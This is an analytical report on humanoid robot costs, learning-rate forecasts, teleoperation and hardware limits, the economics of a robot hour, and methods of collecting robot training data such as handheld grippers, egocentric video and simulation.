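The opposite happened with humanoids. Unitree's prospectus gives its average price per humanoid, and 中国基金报's *宇树科技R1人形机器人降价* (2026) gives the figures for three years. Combining these prices with the margins that 郑 reports and the revenues in 张 (2026), *宇树科技73天过会 人形机器人第一股将至*, gives approximate unit costs and sales.

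| Unitree humanoids | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price (yuan) | 593,400 | 260,400 | 166,400 |
| Gross margin | 87.7% | 69.3% | 63.2% |
| Unit cost, calculated (yuan) | about 73,000 | about 80,000 | about 61,000 |
| Units sold, calculated | 5 | about 410 | about 5,200 |

Unitree's average robot price fell by 72% in two years, while the cost of making a robot fell by only about 16%. China Daily's unit cost figures, 73,200 yuan in 2023 and 62,200 by the third quarter of 2025, are consistent with this calculation. Most of the price cut came from reducing a very large initial margin and switching to smaller models. Unitree cannot repeat it, because giving up the whole remaining margin would lower the average price by only another 63%.

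These figures also allow a rough estimate of the learning rate for humanoids, which hardly anyone has measured. Between the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, Unitree's cumulative sales grew from about 415 to 5,600, or 3.8 doublings. Unit cost fell by 23% over the same period, which is about 7% per doubling. Starting from 2023 gives only 2%, though a baseline of five robots is too small to be reliable. Using prices instead of costs gives 12%. All three estimates mix different models and extras, so they are only illustrative, but the two based on costs are well below the 15 or 20% that forecasters often assume.

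Unitree's rate may improve. According to its prospectus (宇树科技, *招股说明书*, 2026), workers, many of them outsourced, still do most of the assembly by hand. At the end of 2025 the company's machinery had a book value of 11 million yuan, against yearly revenue of 1.7 billion. Automated production lines could therefore still bring savings, if the designs become stable enough to justify building them.

Other makers have also cut prices. Leju's Kuavo robots sold for an average of 308,100 yuan in 2025, almost 26% less than a year earlier. In 2026 Noetix sells its Bumi for 9,998 yuan, Booster's K1 starts at 29,900 yuan, and Astribot's industrial T1 starts at 89,900 yuan. In TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026), EngineAI's chief executive said that a robot fit for factory or household work now costs less than 100,000 yuan, down from more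 than a million three years ago. That implies a fall of more than 90%, but Unitree's accounts show no comparable fall in costs.

The cheapest models are also much smaller than the machines they appear to replace. Unitree's R1 is 1.23 metres tall and weighs about 27 kilograms, according to 每日经济新闻's *宇树宣布大降价，开放现货销售！* (2026). Unitree aims it at developers, schools and hobbyists, and its small joints need to produce far less force than those of an adult-sized robot that lifts boxes. This explains how Unitree's average unit cost can be about $9,000 when McKinsey's lowest bill of materials is $30,000. Most of the price drop from the full-size H1 to the R1 is therefore due to the change of product.

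Subsidies and weak demand also distort prices. Government grants came to 4.8% of Unitree's pre-tax profit in 2025, down from 9.7% in 2024, so direct grants do not explain its low prices. Public money may matter more through the funds that back its rivals and suppliers, and through the government data centres that buy robots. Some sellers have too much stock. *人形机器人价格大降价* (倪, 2026) describes clearance sales in June 2026 of humanoids that buyers had queued for a year earlier at almost a million yuan. Clearance prices reflect what buyers will pay for unsold robots, so they are a poor guide to the cost of making new ones.

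### Forecasts and their assumptions

Bain expects a robot's bill of materials to fall from $40,000–50,000 in 2025 to $10,000–20,000 by 2035. It mainly compares robots with electric cars, whose bill of materials fell by 50 to 60% in a decade. It also assumes that sales reach 6 million robots in 2035, worth more than $120 billion, which implies an average price of about $20,000. The forecast therefore depends on robots being useful enough to sell to a mass market.

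Bain's forecast of a 60 to 70% fall in the robot's production cost looks rather demanding. Roller screws and force sensors make up about 40% of that cost, so a 70 to 80% fall in their price would cut the total by around 30%. To meet the forecast, everything else would have to become roughly 50 to 70% cheaper, including chips and batteries, where Bain thinks major advances may take five to ten years. The 40% share also applies only to designs that use these parts, and many smaller humanoids have no roller screws.

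IDTechEx forecasts selling prices instead of costs. It expects the average humanoid's price to fall from $114,700 in 2024 to $37,000 in 2030, or about 17% a year, as humanoid.guide's *IDTechEx forecasts humanoid robot costs will fall sharply by 2030* reports. Such averages depend heavily on which robots are included, and Unitree's was already around $24,000 in 2025. The market average could reach $37,000 because buyers chose smaller robots, even if no full-size machine became cheaper. IDTechEx also cautions that a lower price does not guarantee a quicker return for the buyer, who still has to get useful work out of the machine.

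Wright's law makes the assumptions easier to inspect. The illustrative table starts with a full-size humanoid whose parts cost $45,000, the middle of Bain's range. It assumes that the industry has made 60,000 humanoids so far, which is close to the true number in late 2026, and applies the same learning rate to every part of the robot.

| Learning rate | Exponent b | Cost at 600,000 cumulative units | Cost at 6 million cumulative units |
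|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | $32,000 | $22,000 |
| 15% | 0.23 | $26,000 | $15,000 |
| 20% | 0.32 | $21,000 | $10,000 |

At the 7% learning rate estimated from Unitree's accounts, the robot would still cost about $28,000 after 6 million units. Reaching that total, a hundredfold increase, takes 6.6 doublings of cumulative production. That would happen by about 2033 with a doubling every year, or by about 2040 with a doubling every two years, so the date of any cost forecast depends on how fast production grows. Bain's numbers fit the same curve. If the industry had made 15 million humanoids by 2035, a two-thirds fall in cost would correspond to a learning rate of about 13%.

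The table probably exaggerates how fast actuators will get cheaper, because it counts humanoids, and some of their parts have a much longer production history. Makers already produce about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid uses six. If makers have produced 30 million in total, another 6 million humanoids would add about 36 million, a little more than one doubling. At a 20% learning rate, that would make the reducers only about 22% cheaper. Roller screws and touch sensors have much shorter histories, so they have more doublings ahead. A careful forecast would give each part its own curve, but few suppliers publish the production and price data this requires.

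Applying another product's learning rate to robots can give very low cost estimates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how advanced AI could speed up technology and industry, starts from 100,000 humanoids and increases cumulative production 100,000-fold, or 16.6 doublings. At the 20% learning rate of solar panels, cost falls by 97.5%, which would bring a $45,000 robot down to about $1,100. For a 60-kilogram machine, that is around $18 a kilogram, not far from the price per kilogram of an ordinary car, although a robot has far more precision machinery per kilogram. At a 10% learning rate, the same robot would cost about $7,800.

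## Is the hardware what holds robots back?

Cheaper robots will sell widely only if they can do useful work. The teleoperation test is one way to find out whether their hardware is good enough. If a person can do a task by controlling the robot, the hardware is adequate for that task and the robot needs a better controller. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, applies this test in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. He argues that a lack of intelligence has always held robotics back, because teleoperated robots could already clean a whole house more than a decade ago. His company sells software that would replace the teleoperator, so he has a stake in the answer.

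### What people can do through a robot

Stanford's PR1, a wheeled prototype from around 2008, is the kind of robot Hausman means. Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos of it unloading a dishwasher, cleaning up a room and bringing someone a beer, and the Stanford Personal Robotics Program states that a person was teleoperating it. The videos show at least that its arms and grippers could make the movements these chores require. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still knew of no robot that had cleaned a kitchen by itself.

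Similarly, Tesla's humanoids served drinks in 2024, apparently under remote control. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software was not, though serving drinks takes little strength or precision.

Measured cases are rarer. In *Teleopit* (2026), a study of remote control for humanoids, an operator made the robot pick up a bottle from a table and put it in a box in 96 of 100 attempts. The researchers trained two policies on the 96 successful recordings. A policy built for this one task succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, and Nvidia's robot foundation model GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 19. With so few trials, neither result differs clearly from the operator's. On a task this simple and well rehearsed, a trained policy now does about as well as the operator, so teleoperation is more informative on harder tasks.

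A robot's performance under human control can understate what its hardware can do. In *SLIM* (2025), people controlling a four-legged robot with an arm were slower and less accurate at finding and picking up a cube than a policy that had learned by trial and error on the same kind of machine. Their most common failure was running out of time, sometimes because the cube had slipped from the fingers. They found it hard to coordinate the arm with the legs, and they got tired. Their commands also sometimes triggered the robot's protection against excessive current, while the policy ran smoothly.

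### What teleoperation leaves out

Demonstrations are usually short, and a robot that works for five minutes may not last a shift. Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis, quoted by Understanding AI, said that a year or two ago Unitree's G1 humanoid could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it had to cool down for 30 to 60. Operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest. That raises the share of time the G1 can work from at most about 14% to between 33% and 60%. Unitree designs for low cost, so more expensive motors may do better.

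Batteries impose a similar limit. Brooks (2026) complains in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that humanoids run for minutes rather than hours and cannot recharge themselves. This is probably the easiest hardware problem to work around. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, describes enhanced versions of Agility's Digit that would run for four hours and dock themselves to charge.

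Wear takes much longer to appear. After a long time in the field, some of Agility's robots began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had flexed over thousands of steps until crouching disconnected a cable, and standing up pushed the cable back in. No demonstration would have exposed this fault. But simpler machines can last a long time. A Sawyer, an upper-body robot without legs from Brooks's former company, had run for 35,236 hours, equivalent to about four years of continuous running, when an Oregon factory shut it down in late 2025.

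A person also compensates for small differences between robots without noticing, and a trained policy may not. In *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026), a policy trained on 120 teleoperated demonstrations inserted a pipe successfully 93.3% of the time. It succeeded in one of ten trials on a second arm of the same model. Another method, which combined recordings from a handheld gripper with 15 minutes of new teleoperation on the second arm, succeeded in three of ten. These samples are tiny, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. A fleet will contain many such differences, and wear will add to them.

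Teleoperation also bypasses the robot's own computer, because the operator's brain does most of the computing. A robot can therefore pass a teleoperation test and still lack the computing power to run software that controls it well enough. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling the Robotic Revolution*, analysed how models from Physical Intelligence and Nvidia run on current hardware and found that smooth, responsive humanoid movement needs substantially more processing, faster memory and better power efficiency than today's systems provide. A fixed arm can use a large computer nearby, but a humanoid that has to work anywhere must carry its chips, a battery to power them and a way to shed heat. Better software may need even more computing power, since larger networks need more computation for every movement.

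Safety also depends on the body. Most legged humanoids have to balance actively and fall if their motors lose power, so the emergency stop that makes an industrial robot safe could make a humanoid more dangerous. Brooks points out in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to move in the same way. He advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size robot while it walks. Agility keeps its robots in enclosures for now and plans to make them slow down or stop when a person comes close. 1X has made its home robot light and compliant, but still excludes families with young children from this year's tests. A light robot also can't carry much or hold up an elderly person. A wheeled base avoids most falls but can't climb stairs.

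### Brooks on touch

Brooks's September 2025 essay is mainly about touch, with legs a side issue. Teleoperators usually cannot feel what the robot touches either, so the teleoperation test cannot show how much a sense of touch would help.

Brooks argues that the three great successes of learning from large data sets, which are speech recognition, image labelling and language models, relied on engineers first putting the data into a form suited to human perception. Enthusiasts often overlook this and describe the networks as working everything out from raw data. Speech recognisers use signal processing that grew out of the telephone network, where engineers had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks have a built-in structure inspired by the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which people invented to carry language over distance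 and time. Nobody has developed anything comparable for touch, so there is no established way to record it, store it or play it back.

He then argues that dexterity depends on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden filmed a woman taking a match from a box and lighting it, which took seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped and fumbled matches and took about four times as long.

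If touch matters this much, video of people working is the wrong training data, because it records the movements but not the forces. Figure and Tesla had both just announced that they would train their humanoids on such video. Brooks also doubts that developers should be teaching robots a policy that chooses each movement from the current sensor readings, because people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

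The match experiment supports a weaker claim than the one Brooks needs. The woman did light the match, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand. She had learned the task with full sensation and had no time to adapt, whereas a policy that never had touch might learn to rely on other signals. One reader of the essay mentioned a person born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag they can't see into and pull out the right object. Another reader suggested that infrared, ultrasound or other sensors could stand in for skin. Brooks said he didn't object to that and was criticising the plan to rely on ordinary cameras alone. His thesis is therefore narrower than his title, but the companies he criticised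 had announced roughly that plan.

### How far grippers and cameras go

Cameras may be able to replace some touch sensing in robots. In *Pixel*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University built a wheeled humanoid for under $15,000, with simple pincer grippers costing under $200 each. Each finger has a soft membrane that bends when it presses on something. A wrist camera records the bending, which gives the policy a visual cue about contact and grip force without a touch sensor. Policies trained on demonstrations by people wearing matching grippers averaged 82% task progress on three difficult mobile tasks. Policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations reached 78.7% on three others. Task progress gives credit for unfinished work, so the robot completed fewer tasks than these figures suggest.

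Other results support this. Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who estimated from videos that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to one to three centimetres. Within a few months, Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key in a lock, which takes far more precision. Recordings of people also helped greatly in Figure's home trials. But touch matters least in chores like making beds, folding towels and tidying toys, because a robot can see whether it is holding a towel, and a towel doesn't break.

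Brooks reports that suction grippers now pick items from jumbled piles much better than jointed hands or standard two-fingered grippers do. This is partly because packaging companies now choose plastics that suction cups can hold without tearing them. Brooks thinks it may be possible to train these grippers on visual data alone, because the suction and the soft cup take care of the contact. Instead of a humanoid hand, he proposes a range of special-purpose grippers for fruit, clothing or small parts. These could make robots very useful without making any one of them general-purpose.

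Jointed hands have improved slowly by comparison. According to Brooks, nobody has made them strong and durable enough for real industrial work, and better learning methods have not sped up progress. Tao and colleagues chose pincers partly to avoid the cost and maintenance of fingers, and accepted that their robot would be worse at moving an object around within its grip. Robots with simple grippers also cannot yet hold several small objects in one hand while working on another, or find things by feel. They are also slow. Physical Intelligence's robot took four to ten times as long as a person on nearly all of the chores in the set that included the key. Some of that delay comes from the software, and nobody has measured how much of it better touch would remove. The evidence so far suggests that poor hands limit the range of tasks and the speed of work, but still allow many useful jobs.

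### What an hour of robot work costs

Slow work may be acceptable if it is cheap. For illustration, suppose a robot costs $30,000 and works for 12,000 hours, which is almost three years at two shifts a day. That comes to $2.50 an hour. Add $1 for upkeep and energy. If one supervisor, who costs $30 an hour, looks after four robots, add another $7.50. The robot then costs $11 an hour. At a third of human speed it needs three hours to do what a person does in one, so a human-equivalent hour costs $33, which is more than the person would cost. As a formula:

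cost per human-equivalent hour = (price ÷ lifetime hours + upkeep + wage ÷ robots per supervisor) ÷ speed relative to a person

The table changes one assumption at a time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Assumption changed | Cost per robot hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $11.00 | $33.00 |
| Robot costs $15,000 | $9.75 | $29.25 |
| Robot is free | $8.50 | $25.50 |
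| Robot lasts only 3,000 hours | $18.50 | $55.50 |
| Robot works at half human speed | $11.00 | $22.00 |
| One supervisor for 20 robots | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| One operator for every robot | $33.50 | $100.50 |

Halving the robot's price saves less than $4 per human-equivalent hour, while having one supervisor oversee 20 robots saves $18. Durability matters more than price in this example, because a robot that wears out after 3,000 hours costs more per hour than one that lasts four times as long and costs twice as much. A successful teleoperated demonstration is little evidence of profitability, because at this speed a robot that needs its own operator costs more than three times as much as employing the person to do the work (last row).

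Real figures are scarce, and most come from sellers. *Amazon's humanoid warehouse robots will eventually cost only $3 per hour* (Kirschner, 2023) reports that Agility's chief executive at the time put Digit's operating cost at $10 to $12 an hour, based on its price and lifespan. He expected it to fall to $2 or $3, plus software. Investors still cite $10 to $12 as today's cost. *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026) does too, but discounts the figure because it comes from a company about to list its shares. Beer adds that a robot working at half a person's pace effectively costs twice as much for the same work.

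Agility's filing for that listing gives prices for its Digit robot. A customer can rent one for about $8,500 a month plus a $25,000 deployment fee, or buy one for about $200,000 plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance (Crowe 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). *Agility Robotics* (Sankar 2026), an investor's analysis of the same filing, puts Agility's own cost at about $240,000 per robot over five years, of which $150,000 is parts.

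If a Digit worked two shifts a day, five days a week, for five years, it would run for 20,800 hours and cost Agility about $11.50 an hour. So the old figure of $10 to $12 is believable as Agility's own cost under good conditions, but customers pay much more. Sankar calculates that a rented Digit on a single shift costs about $49 an hour, roughly double the $24 to $28 an employer pays for warehouse labour. It breaks even at about two shifts a day, but only if it works as fast as a person.

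The five-year life is also mostly an assumption. Agility's robots have logged 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, or only about three five-year lifetimes at two shifts a day. Sankar suspects, based on a $2.8 million write-down in 2025, that the company retired some earlier robots in less than five years. According to The Robot Report, Agility said it was aiming for Digit to pay for itself in under two years compared with a worker who costs $30 an hour. At the purchase prices in the filing, a Digit would have to replace about 4,900 hours of human work a year to meet that target, which is more than two shifts a day at human speed.

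EMSNow's *Humanoid Robots Show Clearer ROI, but Commercial Success Depends on Effective Output* reports IDTechEx's forecast that humanoids' operating costs could fall below $5 an hour by around 2030 at heavily used industrial sites. IDTechEx estimates that a humanoid bought in 2026 could pay for itself in about six months with heavy use, or 15 months with medium use. These estimates look optimistic compared with Agility's prices.

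Hardware prices matter a great deal for a robot as expensive as Digit. Agility hopes to cut the cost of Digit's parts from $150,000 to $30,000 once it builds 10,000 robots a year. Over 20,800 hours, that would save almost $6 an hour, or about $17 per human-equivalent hour for a robot that works at a third of human speed. A further cut to $15,000 would save only about $2 more per human-equivalent hour.

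Whether the robot or its supervision costs more also depends on how much help the robot needs. If a supervisor earns $30 an hour and a robot lasts 12,000 hours, supervision costs more than a $30,000 robot until one person can look after 12 of them. For a $150,000 robot, the threshold is between two and three robots per person. Cheaper hardware therefore helps most with expensive machines that already do narrow jobs almost unaided, while a cheap robot that often gets stuck gains far more from autonomy than from a lower price.

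Homes are a partial exception, because a household robot is idle for most of the day. If a $20,000 robot worked two hours a day for five years, its price would come to about $5.50 an hour, so a discount would matter more than it does in a factory. But a remote expert paid $30 an hour to watch that one robot while it worked would still cost more than five times as much.

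## How short of data is robotics, and how is data being made?

If a robot can do a chore when a person operates it but not on its own, it lacks a good enough controller. Many roboticists think controllers are poor because developers have too little data to train them. The best-known measure of this shortage is the "100,000-year data gap" that Ken Goldberg described in *Science Robotics* in August 2025.

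### From words to years

Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings. He took the conversion to years from a social-media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and did not show the calculation. He gave the same figure for text alone in an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

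The calculation is easy to reproduce. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. The reader never sleeps, so a year has 8,760 hours:

reading time in years = tokens ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 ÷ 60 ÷ 8,760

| Training text | Reading time in hours | Reading time in years |
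|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion tokens (Meta's Llama 2 model) | 85 million | 9,800 |
| 10 trillion tokens | 427 million | 49,000 |
| 20 trillion tokens | 855 million | 98,000 |

Goldberg's 100,000 years (876 million hours) therefore corresponds to about 20 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion at half the reading speed. *From Tokens to States* (2026) estimates that around 10 trillion tokens of text are available for training, so his figure is the right order of magnitude.

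The amount of data available for robotics has changed a lot since 2025. The largest open dataset of robots doing tasks is ABC-130K, according to Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything*, and *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) gives the dataset's size as 3,591 hours. Leading developers report 10,000 to 20,000 hours of robot data, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Recordings of people are far more plentiful. Xiaomi trained the model in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) on more than 100,000 hours recorded with handheld grippers. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) cites press reports of company collections with more than 500,000 hours from wearable devices. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model Dyna-2 used a million hours of first-person video.

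| Collection | What it records | Hours | Times larger Goldberg's 876 million hours are |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | Robots | 3,591 | 244,000 |
| LingBot-VLA | Robots | 20,000 | 44,000 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | People with handheld grippers | 100,000 | 8,800 |
| Largest company collections in Pei's survey | People with wearable devices | 500,000 | 1,800 |
| Dyna-2 | People filmed from their own viewpoint | 1,000,000 | 900 |

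Goldberg also said that at current collection rates a general-purpose robot would be 100,000 years away. That assumes the rate stays constant. Eight hours of teleoperation produce at most eight hours of data, as he told The Robot Report, but companies can hire more operators. Growing from a million hours of data to 876 million (100,000 years) takes just under ten doublings, or about a decade if the total doubles every year.

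### What an hour of robot data is worth

Reading time is an odd unit for robot data because a robot can record far more tokens per second than a person reads. A person who reads 300 words a minute takes in about 6.5 tokens a second. A robot's camera might take ten pictures a second, and a model might turn each picture into 200 tokens, which makes 2,000 a second. At that rate, 500,000 hours of robot data contain 3.6 trillion tokens, more than Llama 2's training text.

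This count is far too generous, because successive pictures are almost identical. The investment firm Wing notes in *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* that 30 frames of a gripper slowly approaching a cup contain much less information than 30 tokens of text. The roboticist Chris Paxton, in *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, assumes one useful token per picture. At ten pictures a second, one robot would need about 6,300 years to collect 2 trillion useful tokens. He raises this to 70,000 robot-years to allow for idle time and wasted effort.

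Robot data also repeats itself on a larger scale. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) notes that counting hours treats similar recordings as independent, even though each task and scene appears in many of them. Fifty people at 13 institutions spent a year recording the DROID dataset, which contains 350 hours of data from 564 scenes. Internet text is more varied because millions of people wrote it, about every subject they cared about.

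Robots do not have to learn everything from robot data. Xiaomi built its policy on Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model that could already recognise objects and follow instructions. In the first training phase of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots working in homes, such as web data and other robots. The model could still control mobile robots in homes it had never seen.

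Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, compares his company's robot data with the datasets for multimodal models instead of with all text. Wing quotes his estimate that the multimodal datasets are 10 to 100 times larger. If he was counting from the roughly 10,000 hours used to train the company's first model, π0, the target would be 100,000 to 1 million hours. Companies already have that much data from people, but the leading models still use far less robot data than that.

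Goldberg thinks 100,000 years of data may instead be too little, because he expects physical skill to need more data than language. Counting tokens can't settle the disagreement, because the 100,000-year figure measures how much people have written. Only training experiments can show how much experience a robot needs.

### Collect more, or engineer more?

In May 2025, the robotics conference ICRA closed with an Oxford-style debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation" (MIT CSAIL, *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*). *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the arguments.

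The case for collecting more data starts from the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods trained on plenty of data have repeatedly beaten systems that experts designed by hand. Paxton used to favour planning and hand-designed modules, but he explains in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* that two inventions changed his mind by making data cheap to collect. They were ALOHA, a low-cost two-armed teleoperation system, and UMI, a handheld gripper. A mobile ALOHA kit with four arms costs about as much as a single research arm did when he was a student. He still expects teleoperation to reach its limits eventually, and thinks that robots will then improve by practising on their own.

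Goldberg accepts the bitter lesson as a long-run prediction, but disagrees with relying on it for the next few years. He wants companies to combine learning with what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, in which separate modules based on geometry and physics estimate where things are, plan movements and correct errors. Engineers can test each module, replace it, and often guarantee how it will behave. The robot then becomes reliable enough to sell, and it collects data as it works. Goldberg's examples are Waymo's robotaxis and the parcel-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded. Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data (about 193,000 hours) in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages.

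That is nearly ten times as much as the largest robot collection in the table above, but it covers only one kind of work. Ambi has used it to teach its machines to stack parcels, a different but related skill. Paxton objects that most working robots repeat the same task in the same place, so they produce very little useful data. The disagreement is therefore about whether robots can spread from one paid job to the next quickly enough, or whether somebody must first pay for data on a wide range of tasks. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, described this to Understanding AI as a chicken-and-egg problem. Robots need to do useful work to collect good data, but they probably need a lot of data before they can do useful work.

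### Teleoperation

Teleoperation produces the most directly usable data, because it records the movements of the robot that will do the job. Somebody has to put the objects back after each attempt, but the equipment has become cheap. A matching arm that the operator moves by hand to control the robot can cost under $300, and a complete two-armed ALOHA station costs about $20,000.

Labour is now the larger expense. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) reports that teleoperation took two people and produced about 14 minutes of data per person-hour, so an hour of data took more than four person-hours. In *PyRUA-DataFarm*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) estimate that the labour for one usable hour costs about $290 in North America, with a range of $190 to $520. They made the estimate with an AI model, and it excludes the robot and the premises.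 They were also quoted $117 an hour for the full service in China, where Pei gives prices of 500 to 1,000 yuan ($73 to $146).

Physical Intelligence took about a year to collect the roughly 10,000 hours of data used to train π0. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of robotics data in 2025, some of it from robots working without an operator.

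Teleoperated data usually lacks touch readings. It tends to come from a few rooms and a narrow set of tasks, and it shows mostly successful attempts.

### Handheld grippers and gloves

The Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI) lets people collect data without a robot. A person does the task with a handheld gripper that has a camera mounted on it. Software combines the video with readings from motion sensors to work out how the gripper moved and how far it opened. Developers train a policy to produce the same gripper movements from the same camera view. To use the policy, they fit a matching gripper and camera to a robot arm, whose controller works out the joint angles. They also have to allow for the arm's limited reach and its delays.

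A UMI gripper costs a few hundred dollars. Three people used it to record 1,400 demonstrations in 30 places with 12 person-hours of work, or about 31 seconds per demonstration. On one task, the gripper was more than three times as fast as teleoperation.

Xiaomi has used the method to collect 100,000 hours of recordings in homes, shops, offices, factories and outdoors. A vision-language model captioned all of them in about two weeks. Xiaomi still needed more than 7,200 hours of data from its own robots to adapt the policy from a handheld gripper to real arms, so handheld data replaced most of the teleoperation but not all of it.

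The recordings contain nothing about the robot's arm and, unless the gripper has extra sensors, nothing about force. They also suit only robots with a similar gripper. To collect data for robot hands with fingers, people wear gloves or exoskeletons. AirExo-2, an exoskeleton for both arms, costs about $600, and its users finished a task in an average of 5.7 seconds, compared with 17.3 seconds by teleoperation. Developers have to convert glove recordings whenever a robot's hand differs from the wearer's.

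### Egocentric video

Recording egocentric video takes only a head-mounted camera and a person using bare hands. To turn the video into training data, Ma and colleagues use software to estimate the position and angle of each wrist, relative to the camera, in every frame. They treat the wrist as a robot's gripper, and the distance between thumb and index finger as a measure of how far the gripper is open.

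Much of the footage is unusable. Ma and colleagues kept 50,000 of their 104,000 hours, cutting passages where the hands were out of view, the estimated positions jumped, or nothing was happening. Internet video shrank from 90,000 hours to 41,000 after filtering and selection. Gen-HumanEgo, a collection of human demonstrations with detailed hand tracking, lost only 2%.

First-person video is the cheapest way to record real physical work. One person produced about 45 minutes of video per hour in the comparison where teleoperation produced 14. Pei reports Chinese prices of 100 to 200 yuan ($15 to $29) per hour of video and gig-worker pay of $1 to $15 an hour. Video is also plentiful. A single release, Egocentric-100K, is several times larger than all the robot data counted in *HumanScale* (2026).

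Goldberg doubted in 2025 that video would help much. He estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of footage, but thought nobody would soon be able to recover precise finger movements from it. Researchers still can't recover precise movements from video, or forces, which a camera doesn't record. But rough estimates of coarse wrist movements have proved useful, and Figure's home trials showed how much recordings of people can help. Karl Pertsch, who helped organise two large open robot datasets, told Davison that human data "is not a silver bullet", because robots still need a lot of their own data for fine control.

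### Simulation, and why it suits walking better than handling

A physics engine stores the position, speed, mass and friction of everything in a virtual scene. When the virtual robot moves, the engine calculates the forces and where everything will be a moment later, and another program draws what the cameras would see. No engine matches reality exactly, so developers randomly vary the friction, masses, delays and lighting between attempts, a technique called domain randomisation. A policy that works across all these variations is more likely to work in the real world.

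Simulated data is fast to make. For its GR00T N1 model, Nvidia generated the equivalent of 6,500 hours of demonstrations in 11 hours. Understanding AI reports that nearly every humanoid maker now teaches its robots to walk in simulation. Skild trained a model for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and it could control a four-legged robot even after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half.

Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking, mainly because of contact and friction. A walking robot pushes against the ground, which is usually rigid, and its makers can measure its body. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot can often correct its balance on the next step. A robot hand must handle new objects of unknown weight and slipperiness, touches them at several points at once, and may bend or squash them.

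Friction can determine whether a grip learned in simulation works on a real object. Two fingers can hold an object only if 2 × the friction coefficient × the grip force is at least equal to its weight. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, the fingers need to grip with 2.9 newtons, but if the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.3, they need 4.9 newtons. A policy that learned in simulation to squeeze with 4 newtons would hold the dry glass and drop the wet one. Randomising the friction in simulation teaches the policy to squeeze harder, which is fine for a glass but may crush a paper cup.

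Physics engines also simplify contact. Solid objects cannot overlap, but this is hard to calculate exactly, so the popular engine MuJoCo lets them sink into each other slightly. This hardly matters for a foot on the floor, but when a robot inserts a plug, the simulated plug may slide into place where a real one would jam. Trial-and-error learning makes the problem worse because it rewards any movement that succeeds in simulation, including one that exploits a flaw in the simulator.

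Trial and error also needs some early success to build on. A robot that moves at random may never hit a nail with a hammer. Researchers teaching a simulated robot to do this in 2017 had to design rewards for intermediate steps, and training took 50 hours. With 25 human demonstrations, training took about six hours and produced better technique.

Still, simulation can teach some handling. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robotic hand entirely in randomised simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. Training took months of computation, and the cube had sensors inside it. The hand succeeded in six of ten attempts on cubes that needed 15 turns and in two of ten on the hardest cubes. More recently, the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 different scenes. The resulting policy could put a real apple on a plate, but the researchers did not test it on tight insertion, cloth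 or food. Another group pretrained a model on 630,000 simulated recordings alone, and it matched π0, which had learned mostly from real robots. Shanghai AI Laboratory concludes that such results are strongest where shape and position decide the outcome and weaker where contact forces do.

Both physics and appearance contribute to the sim-to-real gap. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on simulated versions of five tasks, including nesting cups and folding a towel. With ordinary randomised graphics, the policies succeeded in 26 of 100 trials on a real robot. A video-generating model then redrew the same simulated movements to look like real footage, and policies trained on that footage succeeded in 93 trials. Policies trained on the same number of teleoperated recordings succeeded in 84. So for these tasks, most of the gap came from how the scenes looked. None of the five requires a tight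 fit, though, so the result is weak evidence about jobs such as plugging in a cable.

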